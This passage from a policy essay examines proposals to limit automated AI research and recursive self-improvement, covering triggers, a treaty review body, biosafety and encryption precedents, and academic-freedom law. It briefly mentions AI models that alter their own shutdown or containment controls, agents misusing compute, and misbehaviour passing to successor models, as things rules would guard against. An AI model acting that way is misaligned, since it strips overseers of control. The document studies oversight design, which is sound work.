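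### Whether the danger is overstated

The fear of a runaway loop depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier. A simple model makes this precise. Let C stand for the capability of AI systems, and suppose it grows at the rate

dC/dt = k × C<sup>p</sup>

where k and p are constants. If p is 1, capability doubles at regular intervals. If p is 1.2, each doubling takes only 87 per cent as long as the one before, and if p is 0.8, each takes 15 per cent longer. On paper, any value above 1 leads to infinite capability at a definite date. With p at 1.2 and a first doubling of 12 months, that date is less than eight years away. In practice the growth would slow once it ran into limits on chips, electricity or the time that experiments take.

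Nobody has a good estimate of p. The length of software tasks that models can complete used to double every seven months, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) now puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months. This suggests that p is above 1, but a single large gain from better tools would also shorten the doubling time for a while, even if the next generation of tools brought much less. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) argues that there are not even clear frameworks for thinking about the likely outcomes.

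Sceptics doubt that the self-improvement loop deserves so much attention. Higgins (2026), in *Hyster-AI*, calls fears of uncontrollable AI unfounded, although he grants that self-improvement sounds concerning. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in self-improvement is, and points out that METR's findings appeared shortly before Anthropic's planned stock market listing, at a hoped-for value of $1.4 trillion. A company about to sell shares does benefit if people think its product is improving itself. But METR took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of its models, and Google, which had similar commercial reasons to exaggerate, reported no significant acceleration in October.

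Anthropic also describes a future in which progress stalls, perhaps because more data and compute do not produce good research judgement, but it considers this unlikely. In that future, a ban on automated research would have few drawbacks or benefits. The case for a limit is strongest if p might be above 1, because each advance would then leave governments less time to respond than the last.

### What the proposals would restrict

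In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the means to slow down if that proves necessary, and did not ask for a ban. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that they included the chief executives of Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence.

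The proposals that followed differ greatly in strength. Representative Whitesides's office described the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act as a direct response to the statement. The act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology track how AI systems contribute to building AI, which would give officials better evidence without restricting anyone.

Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, announced a much stronger bill in September, the Human Control Over AI Act. He does not appear to have introduced it by early December, so its main provisions are known from a summary given to CNBC. According to Stan (2026), in *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports*, the bill would forbid two kinds of models until federal safeguards exist and a new agency approves the activity: those that recursively self-improve, and those that change their own core objectives,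 containment or shutdown controls without human involvement.

The second prohibition is easier to apply, because investigators can check whether a model altered its own shutdown controls. The first would depend on how the final text defines self-improvement. If an engineer asks Claude to suggest a better training method and the company uses it for the next Claude, readers could disagree about whether that is recursive self-improvement or engineering. The agency would also license training and deployment and place independent auditors inside the companies. Employees who disabled safeguards or logging would face criminal penalties. These provisions could slow automated research even if courts read the ban narrowly.

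A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders introduced on 3 September is broader. According to MeriTalk, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause all advanced AI development until Congress sets safety rules. It would therefore stop both human and automated frontier research. The same month, several heads of state issued *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. Replying for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, Brakel (2026) said in *We must pressure AI companies* that companies should immediately limit their use of recursive self-improvement.

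*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) takes a more permissive approach. It starts from a principle that an international group of scientists proposed in 2024, that no AI system should improve itself or other systems without explicit human approval and assistance, but it does not call for a ban. Developers would have to keep understanding how their systems are trained and tested, detect agents that misuse compute, tell their governments about new catastrophic risks and protect their software from theft. These duties would make automated research safer for the developer's own country, but they would not reassure a rival that the research has slowed.

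Huxiu's article has the most detailed scheme, with five levels of independence:

| What the AI system does | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Ordinary help with research | No extra limits |
| Automatic improvement towards a fixed goal | Isolated operation and saved logs |
| Proposes its own hypotheses and changes to a model's structure | Limited access to resources, and compulsory outside testing |
| Carries out most of the research process | Special licence and continuous audit |
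| Runs the whole loop | No unsupervised development, and joint international assessment of every experiment |

The second rule would restrict a student's overnight search for good training settings more heavily than an engineer's use of a far more capable coding assistant. The third would probably cover Anthropic's supervision experiment. The article also calls for different systems or people to handle the different stages of research, so that the system that proposes a change cannot also judge it. This is useful because a company could comply without giving up automation, and an auditor could check compliance from records of who approved what.

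The Institute for Security and Technology is working on thresholds for such rules, but says there is no consensus on what should trigger closer monitoring or a pause. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Krystal Jackson, the institute's research director for AI security, asks which configurations of AI systems need stronger safeguards and how to tell them apart from routine development.

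### Four possible triggers

**The share of changes made without human direction** seems the most direct measure of automation, but the result depends heavily on what officials count. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code* reports that AI generated three-quarters of Google's new code, which people then reviewed. DeepMind later counted only changes that needed no person to steer or contribute, and these made up about 12 per cent. A limit triggered at 50 per cent would apply under the first count but not the second.

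Companies could also satisfy the rule with cursory approvals. An employee who approves 240 changes in an eight-hour day has two minutes for each. Anthropic already finds human code review a bottleneck, so employees would face strong pressure to approve changes quickly. Counting changes also gives each one equal weight, though one new training method may matter more than a thousand small repairs.

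**The compute given to research agents** is easier to measure, at least in facilities that inspectors already monitor. But the total would have to include the compute used by experiments that agents start, as well as the compute used to run the agents. Experiments use most of a company's compute, so if agents start most of them, the limit would restrict nearly all of the company's research. If only experiments without human approval count, the rule again depends on whether people actually review the experiments they approve.

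**A limit based on measured speed-up** would allow any amount of automation until it had a large effect. METR's estimates show how hard such a limit would be to apply. Suppose it took effect once AI made progress 1.5 times as fast as before. With METR's main estimate of 1.9, and AI responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, the speed-up due to AI would be 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7, and the limit would apply. With the estimate of 1.4, it would be about 1.3, and the limit would not apply. Anthropic's own safety policy has thresholds for accelerated research, and it is similarly uncertain whether they have been crossed. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted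 in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), thinks Anthropic has also crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

Companies could not settle such disputes by asking their staff. In March 2026 the median respondent among 130 Anthropic researchers estimated that AI had increased output fourfold. METR (2026) had criticised an earlier staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. A speed-up can also be measured only after months of faster progress, which is too late if the loop is accelerating.

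Inspectors can test an AI system's ability to do research before anyone uses it for that purpose. They could repeat a test like Owen and Bye's with several unpublished methods and set a limit well above 15 per cent. But the result depends on the scaffolding and how much compute the model gets. A company can also spend far more than an outside tester, so a model that fails a public test may succeed in the company's laboratory.

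The table shows how each trigger would treat older tools and ordinary assistants.

| Trigger | Automated tuning program | Coding assistant | Agent that designs experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes without human direction | Covered, if settings count as changes | Exempt if a person directs each change | Covered |
| Compute | Covered if its searches are large | Exempt, unless usage across a company counts | Covered above the limit |
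| Measured speed-up | Exempt, since past progress already includes it | Covered if assistants speed up the company enough | Covered only after it has an effect |
| Ability to do research | Exempt | Covered if the same model can do research | Covered |

The last row is awkward because the coding assistant and the research agent are often the same model with different instructions and permissions. A test of ability would work better as a first filter than as the whole rule, which would take the assistant away from ordinary programmers. Models that pass the test could still write code and run experiments that a person had specified, but they would need approval to choose and pursue a line of research or to start training a successor. A compute limit on agents' experiments would help catch companies whose approvals had become a formality. Tuning programs would fail the test, so these rules would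 not restrict them however much compute they used, though other limits on training might.

### Easier to justify, harder to observe

A limit on automated research would restrict people less than the research bans in the MIRI draft. The mathematician in the earlier example could still prove a theorem about optimisers, publish it and teach it. No one would lose a career for studying a forbidden subject, and an AI system has no claim to academic freedom. Companies might also be more willing to accept the limit, since some of their leaders have asked for tools to pace this work. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same.

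Another argument for limiting these systems is that keeping people involved in the research would give them a chance to notice safety problems. People can question a colleague about an odd result, but they may not notice a flaw that an AI system passes on to its successor. Anthropic worries that rare misbehaviour in today's models could become more common and harder to understand as models build their successors.

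The limit still affects human researchers, because it takes away a tool. A small university team that uses agents to run experiments it could never run with its own staff would lose more than a company with thousands of engineers. A ban on automation would not replace the other limits on research, because human research would continue to weaken any fixed cap on training.

Observing compliance is the bigger problem. A team of human researchers leaves traces such as job advertisements, salaries and published papers, and any member might report a violation. An automated laboratory could have only a handful of staff and thousands of AI agents. These agents would write code and start jobs on chips, as agents building ordinary software do, so to tell the two apart, inspectors might have to look at what people ask the agents to do.

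Capable models are also easy to copy. Once a developer releases the weights of a model that can do research, no government can recall them, and the best open-weight models are only months behind the best proprietary ones. A state could publicly forbid its companies to automate research while secretly automating its own with a downloaded model.

A violator would need chips to run AI systems that do research, which helps inspectors somewhat. If the $18,000 for Anthropic's supervision project had all been spent on H100s at $3 an hour, it would have paid for 6,000 hours on one chip. The 16 chips that the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored could provide that much computing time in about 16 days. But they could not easily run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each, while 16 H100s have 1.28 terabytes of fast memory between them.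 A violator could use a smaller model or accept much slower work, but either would reduce the advantage of cheating.

That protection will shrink as smaller models improve. A model that fits easily on 16 chips may eventually do research as well as Mythos Preview does now, and a ban on automated research would then be about as hard to verify as a ban on human research in small laboratories. Governments that want such a limit therefore have reason to agree on it, and on rules for releasing model weights, while the most capable research agents still need large, visible groups of chips.

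## Deciding which research may go ahead

Some projects will fall near the boundary of prohibited research, however carefully negotiators define it. A laboratory director needs to be able to ask someone whether such a project is allowed before an experiment starts. The answer must remain valid even if the results are unexpected.

### The Research Controls division

Under the MIRI draft treaty, the Research Controls division, one of seven in the agreement's technical body, would decide which research is prohibited. Each member state sends a representative to the division, but the article on research does not say how the representatives vote or whether they must be scientists. They work under a Director-General, whom the Executive Council appoints for four years and can recall. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can veto any decision of the technical body.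 If the division reclassified a training method as prohibited, either country could overrule it, but Britain or India could do so only after joining the council.

The division decides whether restricted research is prohibited or controlled. Controlled research may continue if the state monitors it and lets the division review it. Research that is not restricted may go ahead freely. Scher and colleagues require researchers to register training runs above 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but not ordinary projects. In a later paper, Scher proposes that organisations and people whose work is likely to come close to restricted research register their plans in advance. AI systems could do much of the sorting, which would make it far faster than the review of medical studies by ethics boards and drug regulators.

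The draft requires the division to answer questions from researchers, organisations and states, but it sets no deadline and has no provision protecting someone who relies on a favourable answer. A usable system would need both, along with written rulings that other laboratories could read once trade secrets were removed. It would also need a right of appeal to people who had not made the original decision, which the draft's articles on research do not give researchers. States commit to a process for settling disputes, so a university would probably have to persuade its government to take up the case.

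The division can revise its categories at any time, on its own initiative or on request, subject to the same vetoes. Wolinetz (2024) made the case for flexible oversight in biology, telling a US Senate committee that policy seldom moves as quickly as science. The current American rules on dangerous pathogens require a review at least every four years. If AI methods became three times as efficient each year, they could become 81 times as efficient between reviews on that schedule.

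Scher argues that registration would also remove excuses, because any prohibited project would either have been registered and misclassified by officials, or have gone unregistered, in which case the researchers had clearly broken the rules. But a correctly classified project can still produce something nobody expected, and Scher accepts that it is inherently difficult to predict where research will lead.

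### An interpretability study that saves compute

Suppose a university team wants to study how a language model's internal workings develop during training. This is interpretability research, which many safety researchers hope will reveal whether a model is deceptive or has dangerous aims. The team plans to train several small models, using 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP in total, and record how each batch of text changes them.

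At the proposal stage, the study appears to fall outside the controls in the paper's version of the draft, because the team is not trying to improve training and its models are far below the monitoring threshold. A cautious official might still classify it as controlled, since the draft counts data selection among the methods used to build frontier models, and knowing which texts change a model is close to knowing which texts to leave out.

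**At the discovery stage**, the team finds that 40 per cent of the text has almost no effect after the first few days of training. Without it, the models reach the same scores with 60 per cent of the compute, an efficiency gain of about 1.67 times (1 / 0.6). The book's broader wording makes this restricted research, whatever the team intended. Under the paper's version, the division would have to decide whether the saving is "dramatic" without knowing whether it would hold in a large model.

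The draft requires each state to establish "secure infrastructure for reporting and containment of inadvertent discoveries" and to share the reports with the division. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from the US Department of Energy's procedures for reporting incidents and handling different kinds of sensitive data. But the clause does not specify whether a team that makes such a discovery may continue its study, or whether reporting promptly protects the team from the penalties that the same article requires. Without that protection, a researcher who fears punishment would be safest deleting the result and telling no one. The treaty should promise immunity to anyone who reports an accidental discovery within a fixed time.

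Even an honest team would struggle to contain this method, because a colleague could learn it from one sentence. The team's report would also spread it, since under the draft the technical body passes everything it receives to the United States and China. Both main rivals would therefore learn of each accidental discovery. This would stop either from gaining a private advantage, but it would also give both a collection of untested methods to use if the agreement collapsed. The division could reduce that risk by asking only for the size of the saving and a general description, and leaving the details sealed with the team's own government.

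**At the publication stage**, the team could not release the method if the division had ruled it prohibited, since the draft forbids publishing or teaching such research. The team might publish only its findings about how models learn, but a competent reader could work out what to try from a chart showing that much of the text had no effect. Scher proposes that officials review controlled research before publication, which some countries' courts may not allow. Computer scientists also often post code while they work, so a review of the finished paper could come months too late.

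The division would then have to decide what to do about similar studies. If it moved them all into the controlled category, other interpretability teams would face delays because of one team's chance discovery. If it did nothing, another team would probably make the same discovery.

### Where biologists have drawn the line

Biologists have dealt with versions of this problem for fifty years. In 1974 a group of American scientists asked colleagues to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. The next year, a conference at Asilomar in California replaced the pause with voluntary rules that matched the strictness of containment to the expected danger. They barred a few kinds of experiment, including cloning DNA that came from highly pathogenic organisms or contained toxin genes.

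A biologist could apply that boundary before starting work, because it depended on where the DNA came from. The rules were voluntary, so there is no official list of the projects they stopped. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned them into guidelines in 1976, then relaxed the guidelines over the following years as the feared accidents did not occur. The early rules were therefore probably too strict, but the experiments they allowed provided the evidence for loosening them. An AI agreement would be harder to correct, because only a large training run can show that a method is harmless at scale.

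Later disputes concerned gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new properties, such as spreading more easily. In October 2014 the US government paused funding for projects "reasonably anticipated" to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals through the respiratory route. The pause initially covered 21 projects, and NIH later let 10 of them continue. In some of these, researchers were adapting the MERS virus to infect mice so that they could test treatments. Around the same time, according to Medical Xpress (2014), officials applied separate rules to a few hundred projects involving 15 listed pathogens and found that only a handful needed special attention.

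The 2017 replacement required review of work reasonably anticipated to create, transfer or use "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens". Over the next five years the health department reviewed only three projects. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported critics' complaints that the evaluation was largely secret and did not cover research without federal money.

In 2022 NIH rebuked Boston University for not asking permission before its scientists combined the original Covid virus with the spike protein of the Omicron variant. The hybrid was less lethal to mice than the original strain (Genetic Literacy Project, *COVID research transparency*, 2022). But it was more lethal than Omicron, so whether the scientists had made a virus more dangerous depended on which parent strain was the baseline. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty in choosing which older method to compare a new one with.

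A clearer policy followed in May 2024. It covered more research than before, but less than an earlier proposal that had alarmed many scientists, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter controls, told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it deserved an A minus. The policy never took effect. On 5 May 2025, one day before it was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order requiring a replacement within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

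The order told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defined this as work that sought or achieved any of seven outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to treatment, and that could have significant consequences for society. Several experts called the wording vague and too broad, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported, but the government applied it at once. According to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), 40 projects were suspended in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, and some were antibody studies with no direct connection to a pathogen.

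The new rules missed their deadline, as Reason (2025) noted that September, and came out more than ten months late. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the seven outcomes and extends the funding ban to work with "a substantial risk of achieving" them. Work that only "could potentially" lead to one needs approval from an independent review body, which should normally decide within 90 days. Instead of relying on a list of pathogens, the policy requires researchers to judge the likely consequences of their own work and record their conclusion in writing. Each year, the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements that a project poses no such risk.

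A scientist whose permitted work unexpectedly appears to meet the definition must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Someone who fails to recognise and report such a result can lose federal funding for up to five years. This rule is much more specific than the MIRI draft's clause on accidental discoveries, but it can punish an honest failure to notice as well as concealment.

Lipsitch thought the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, said the policy's broad categories would impede work on infectious diseases. The policy gave agencies until mid-November 2026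 to issue detailed guidance to institutions, and the 2025 suspensions continue until the guidance and the review system are in place.

The policy largely exempts purely computational research, even the design of new pathogens, until someone proposes to make one. AI regulators could not make the same exemption, because in AI the computational work itself produces the dangerous thing.

### Mirror life

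Many biological molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use one form of each. Mirror life would be built from the opposite forms. Immune systems might fail to recognise mirror bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued in the journal Science that nobody should create mirror life unless compelling evidence showed it would be safe. They did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as drugs.

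Nobody could yet build a mirror organism, so the call stopped no finished project and threatened few careers. A footnote in the 2026 American policy also adds the "creation of mirror organisms" to the banned outcomes. Scientists still disagree about whether a ban is right at this stage, according to Huxiu. The intermediate steps are harder to classify than the organism itself. A mirror ribosome, for example, could make valuable drugs, but it would also be a major part of a mirror cell. Nobody can yet build superintelligence either, but large companies already depend on the steps towards it.

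### Stopping harmless work and passing dangerous work

When dangerous projects are rare, most of the projects that even a good reviewer stops will be harmless. Suppose that 10 out of 1,000 registered projects are dangerous, and that the reviewer stops nine of them, misses one, and also stops 5 per cent of the harmless projects. The reviewer stops about 59 projects in total, of which about 50 are harmless.

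How cautious the reviewer should be depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that a project is dangerous, C the cost of stopping a harmless one and L the loss from passing a dangerous one. It makes sense to stop the project if

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If L is 99 times C, the reviewer should stop anything with more than a 1 per cent chance of being dangerous. The loss from passing one improved training method would rarely be as large as human extinction, and a reviewer who assumed it always was would stop almost everything. At the historical rate, the interpretability team's 1.67-fold gain equals about five and a half months of progress, so passing it by mistake would weaken the agreement without ending it. A discovery on the scale of the transformer would equal about two years of progress. The division could therefore accept more doubt about small improvements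 and be strictest with new architectures and with methods that would hide training from inspectors.

The burden of proof determines what happens when nobody knows p. The mirror-life proposal puts it on anyone who wants to create the organism. The 2026 pathogen policy puts much of it on researchers, who must assess their own work and satisfy the review body, and a project is not approved by default if the 90-day target is missed. Officials also have reason to be cautious, because the public may blame them for an accident but will seldom hear about a treatment that nobody developed. An AI agreement could counter that caution by treating silence as consent after, say, 30 days for projects that appear free of controls, while requiring explicit approval for controlled ones. It could also require publication of how often appeals succeed, which would show whether the division was stopping too much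 research.

### Exempting safety research

Safety researchers have a good claim to special treatment, because the halt is supposed to give them time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to do safety work on each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Slower development helps them only if they are allowed to keep working. Scher and colleagues suggest that states might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have a record of success over many years. Officials who held up interpretability studies would then prolong the halt. *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could misuse alignment methods, also opposes stopping alignment research, partly because failures have greater consequences as AI systems act with less supervision.

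The objection is that "safety" can describe almost anything an AI company does. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* includes designing and building trustworthy systems as well as testing them. A company could honestly present most of its ordinary research as an effort to make its models more reliable. For example, researchers developed training on human ratings partly to make AI systems follow people's wishes, but it also helped turn language models into products that hundreds of millions of people use.

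American biology policy has moved away from a broad exemption of this kind. The Dispatch reports that under the 2024 rules, gain-of-function work aimed at countermeasures, such as testing antiviral drugs, did not need regulatory review. The 2026 policy still permits the development of essential countermeasures but tells reviewers to weigh their benefits against the possible harm. This closes a loophole but delays some vaccine and drug research.

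An AI agreement could exempt specific activities rather than everyone with a safety purpose. Researchers at universities or companies could freely examine or test existing models, as long as they did not train a more capable one. Much interpretability work would qualify. Studies that trained new models, like the one in the example, would need registration but could expect quick approval. The MIRI draft already lets the technical body authorise exceptions for safety evaluations, even to the ban on large training runs.

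The exemption should protect the researchers without releasing every result. The interpretability team could finish its study without penalty, but its shortcut would stay off the whitelist for larger training runs. This approach would not work for methods that must be used in training to improve safety. If a method made models both more honest and much better at research, the division would have to decide whether the gain in safety justified the gain in capability, and either the United States or China could veto its decision.

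## Reconciling the limits with academic freedom

Some researchers whom officials turned down would go to court. Judges would ask exactly what the government had restricted, because most legal systems treat a refused grant, a refused licence, a blocked paper and a prison sentence very differently.

### The protections a state would have to respect

The widest protection in international law is Article 15(3) of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, in which states undertake to "respect the freedom indispensable for scientific research". More than 170 states have ratified the covenant, including China in 2001. The United States signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so of the two states that would lead the MIRI agreement, it binds only China. According to Schabas (2023), in *Codifying the human right to science*, the Soviet Union argued during the drafting that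 research must pursue progressive aims, but failed to get this into the text. The freedom therefore does not depend on whether a government approves of the research's purpose.

The UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which monitors the covenant, interprets the clause in its *General comment No. 25* (2020). The comment is not binding, but it is the most authoritative guide available. Researchers should be free to choose their aims and methods, work with colleagues abroad and share their results where possible. A state may limit this freedom only by law, only to promote "the general welfare in a democratic society", and only in ways compatible with the nature of the right. If several measures would work, it must choose the least restrictive. A limit on the content of research, rather than on, for example, how researchers treat human subjects, carries "a strict burden of justification".

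The covenant's drafters deliberately left national security out of the permitted grounds for limiting the right. A state could defend a research ban as a way to save lives, but would find it harder to defend one meant to preserve its lead over a rival. The covenant also does not let states suspend the right in an emergency.

A treaty would not excuse its members from these duties. The committee has considered a similar case, the UN drug conventions, which hinder research on cannabis and other substances. It treats a ban on such research as a limit that states must justify, and wants them to revise the conventions' lists of substances regularly because some classifications had little scientific support. But in the same comment, the committee urges states to make agreements against the gravest risks from technology, and names AI-based autonomous weapons as an example.

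In the European Union, Article 13 of the Charter of Fundamental Rights requires that scientific research be "free of constraint" and that states respect academic freedom. According to the official explanation in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 13*, this right derives from freedom of thought and expression and can be limited. Under Article 52(1) (EUR-Lex), any limit must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. The Charter binds member states only when they apply EU law, and judges have little experience with Article 13. The EU's Court of Justice first dealt with it in 2020, after Hungary had forced out the Central European University (Kovács, 2024, *Academic freedom in Europe*).

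Article 5(3) of Germany's Basic Law states that "research and teaching shall be free". The article's general limits on speech and the press do not apply to research and teaching, so the Constitutional Court allows a restriction only if it protects another constitutional value, such as life or health. Germany still restricts some research. Since 1991, scientists who use human embryos for research have faced up to three years in prison under the Embryo Protection Act. In 2010 the Constitutional Court upheld strict rules on genetically modified crops, including field trials, although scientists had not settled the long-term effects. A German government could cite that judgment to defend limits on AI research if experts disagreed about the danger.

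The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech and does not mention research. McDonald, a legal scholar, concludes that it covers expression during the research process but does not directly cover conduct such as most experiments. Others have tried to extend it to experiments by arguing that they are expressive or that scientists need them to have anything to say. Ram (2017) finds both analogies unhelpful and proposes protecting the production of knowledge in its own right. The Supreme Court has never decided the question, but it presumes that prior restraints, which are orders that block publication in advance, are unconstitutional.

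China's constitution also guarantees freedom of scientific research, in Article 47, but Article 51 forbids citizens to use their freedoms against the interests of the state or society. Chinese courts cannot strike down a statute. A law revised in 2021 already bans research that endangers national security or violates scientific ethics. Since December 2023, ethics rules have required a second expert review for some projects, including highly autonomous decision systems that could affect safety or health. In 2019 a court sentenced He Jiankui, who had edited the genes of embryos that were later born as children, to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China could therefore adopt a research ban faster than Germany or the United States, but its researchers would have little protection if officials misused the ban.

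### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

Article 2(6) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, exempts AI built and used only for scientific research. Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market or into service, except tests in real-world conditions. The Act's preamble gives respect for the freedom of science as a reason.

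The first exemption is narrow. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, notes that a model with several purposes does not qualify. He also notes that the Act distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research without defining either, and suggests borrowing definitions from the EU's law on chemicals. That law defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year, and counts scaling up a production process as product development. By analogy, an AI company's small tests of a new attention method might count as scientific research, while its full-sized validation run might count as product development.

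The research exemption in Article 2(6) probably does not cover a general-purpose model that a company uses to help design its next one, because the model also has other uses. It is unclear whether the Act applies to a model that a company uses only internally, though Pistillo thinks the better reading is that it usually does. Universities can lose the exemption too. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns that a demonstration on a research group's website can count as an AI system under the Act.

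The AI Act's research exemption limits only the scope of that Act and gives nobody a right to do AI research. Article 2(8) leaves research subject to other EU law, so the Union could pass a separate act to carry out a treaty. It would need one because the AI Act mainly regulates systems that people sell or use, and an experiment can improve a method without producing such a system. The Act also excludes systems used only for military or national security purposes, where a government would be most likely to hide a banned programme.

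### What happened with encryption

Encryption is the closest precedent, because the American government tried to control algorithms that anyone with a computer could use. Until the 1970s the National Security Agency (NSA) had most of the country's expertise in making and breaking codes. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two people to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. A year later, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT devised RSA, a practical system based on the same idea.

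American law treated encryption equipment, and technical information about it, as munitions. In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee writing as a private citizen, warned the engineering society IEEE that presenting cryptography papers at an international conference could amount to exporting arms without a licence. MIT delayed mailing the RSA paper to the thousands of people who had asked for it. Hellman presented his students' work himself at the conference that October, on the advice of Stanford's lawyers, because a prosecution would have hurt the students more than him.

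In 1978 the government imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, who had invented a voice scrambler in Seattle, after each applied for a patent. It withdrew both orders within months, following protests. In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers advised the White House that using the export rules to require licenses for publishing private research was unconstitutional, but the rules stayed in force.

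Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, then sought a compromise. In 1981 an American Council on Education study group recommended a voluntary scheme in which authors would send papers to the agency before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. Davida, a member of the group, dissented, arguing that even voluntary restraint was unnecessary and would harm research. Many authors took part, and the agency seldom objected, but its objections had little force. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, but someone passed a copy to the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

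The export rules became harder to defend as computers spread. In the 1990s the government let Philip Karn, an engineer, export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but not a floppy disk with the same programs. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption algorithm called Snuffle. Rozenshtein recounts in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that the State Department refused permission for both the program and the paper describing it.

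Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a district court ruled that his source code, the version of a program that people write and read, was speech. In May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed, two to one, but expressly did not extend its ruling to object code, the version that machines run. That September the full court decided to rehear the case and withdrew the panel's opinion. The government relaxed its rules in January 2000, and the rehearing never took place. The district court dismissed the remaining dispute in 2003 because Bernstein no longer faced a concrete threat of prosecution.

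In the other case, Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for a course. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, since programmers use it to exchange ideas. It did not strike down the export rules, but sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new ones. Neither case reached the Supreme Court. The Junger decision binds only federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, and the withdrawn Bernstein opinion binds no court, although other judges have cited its reasoning.

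Even code that counts as speech can be subject to limits. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was protected speech, but upheld an order against distributing it because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed. Rozenshtein applies the same distinction to AI. People use source code to explain ideas, but model weights are billions of numbers that even an expert cannot read, and they mainly instruct a machine. Another article in Lawfare argues instead that laws on language models regulate pure speech. If Rozenshtein is right, American law gives the least protection to the finished model and the most to a paper explaining how to build a better one. This makes a research ban harder to defend, because it would mainly restrict such papers.

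The dispute lasted more than twenty years. The controls failed to keep the science secret, but they delayed strong encryption in ordinary products. Companies had to sell weakened versions abroad, often with 40-bit keys, which have only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1997 a Berkeley student using about 250 workstations found such a key in three and a half hours. The government gave way largely because American software companies were losing business, and the lawsuits added pressure.

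### Nuclear secrets and the rule of openness

Nuclear physics is a more encouraging precedent for a ban, at least on the surface. Scientists started the secrecy themselves. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes how Leo Szilard and colleagues held back several papers from 1940 onwards, including one showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists, whose own measurements of graphite were wrong, turned to heavy water and never obtained enough of it.

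The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 went much further. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covers the design of nuclear weapons and the production of their material. This information is "born secret", meaning secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never seen a government document. Under a similar rule for AI, the interpretability team's finding in the earlier example, that 40 per cent of its training text had no effect, would have been secret immediately. A student who mentioned it at lunch might have committed a crime before any official knew of the result.

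The only major test of the "born secret" rule came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, planned to print an article by Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had worked it out from public sources and interviews. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked publication in March, reasoning that wrongly allowing the article could contribute to nuclear war, a worse harm than wrongly restricting the press. While an appeal was pending, a newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, with much of the same information. The government dropped the case, and the magazine published the article that November. No appeals court has ruled on whether the rule is constitutional.

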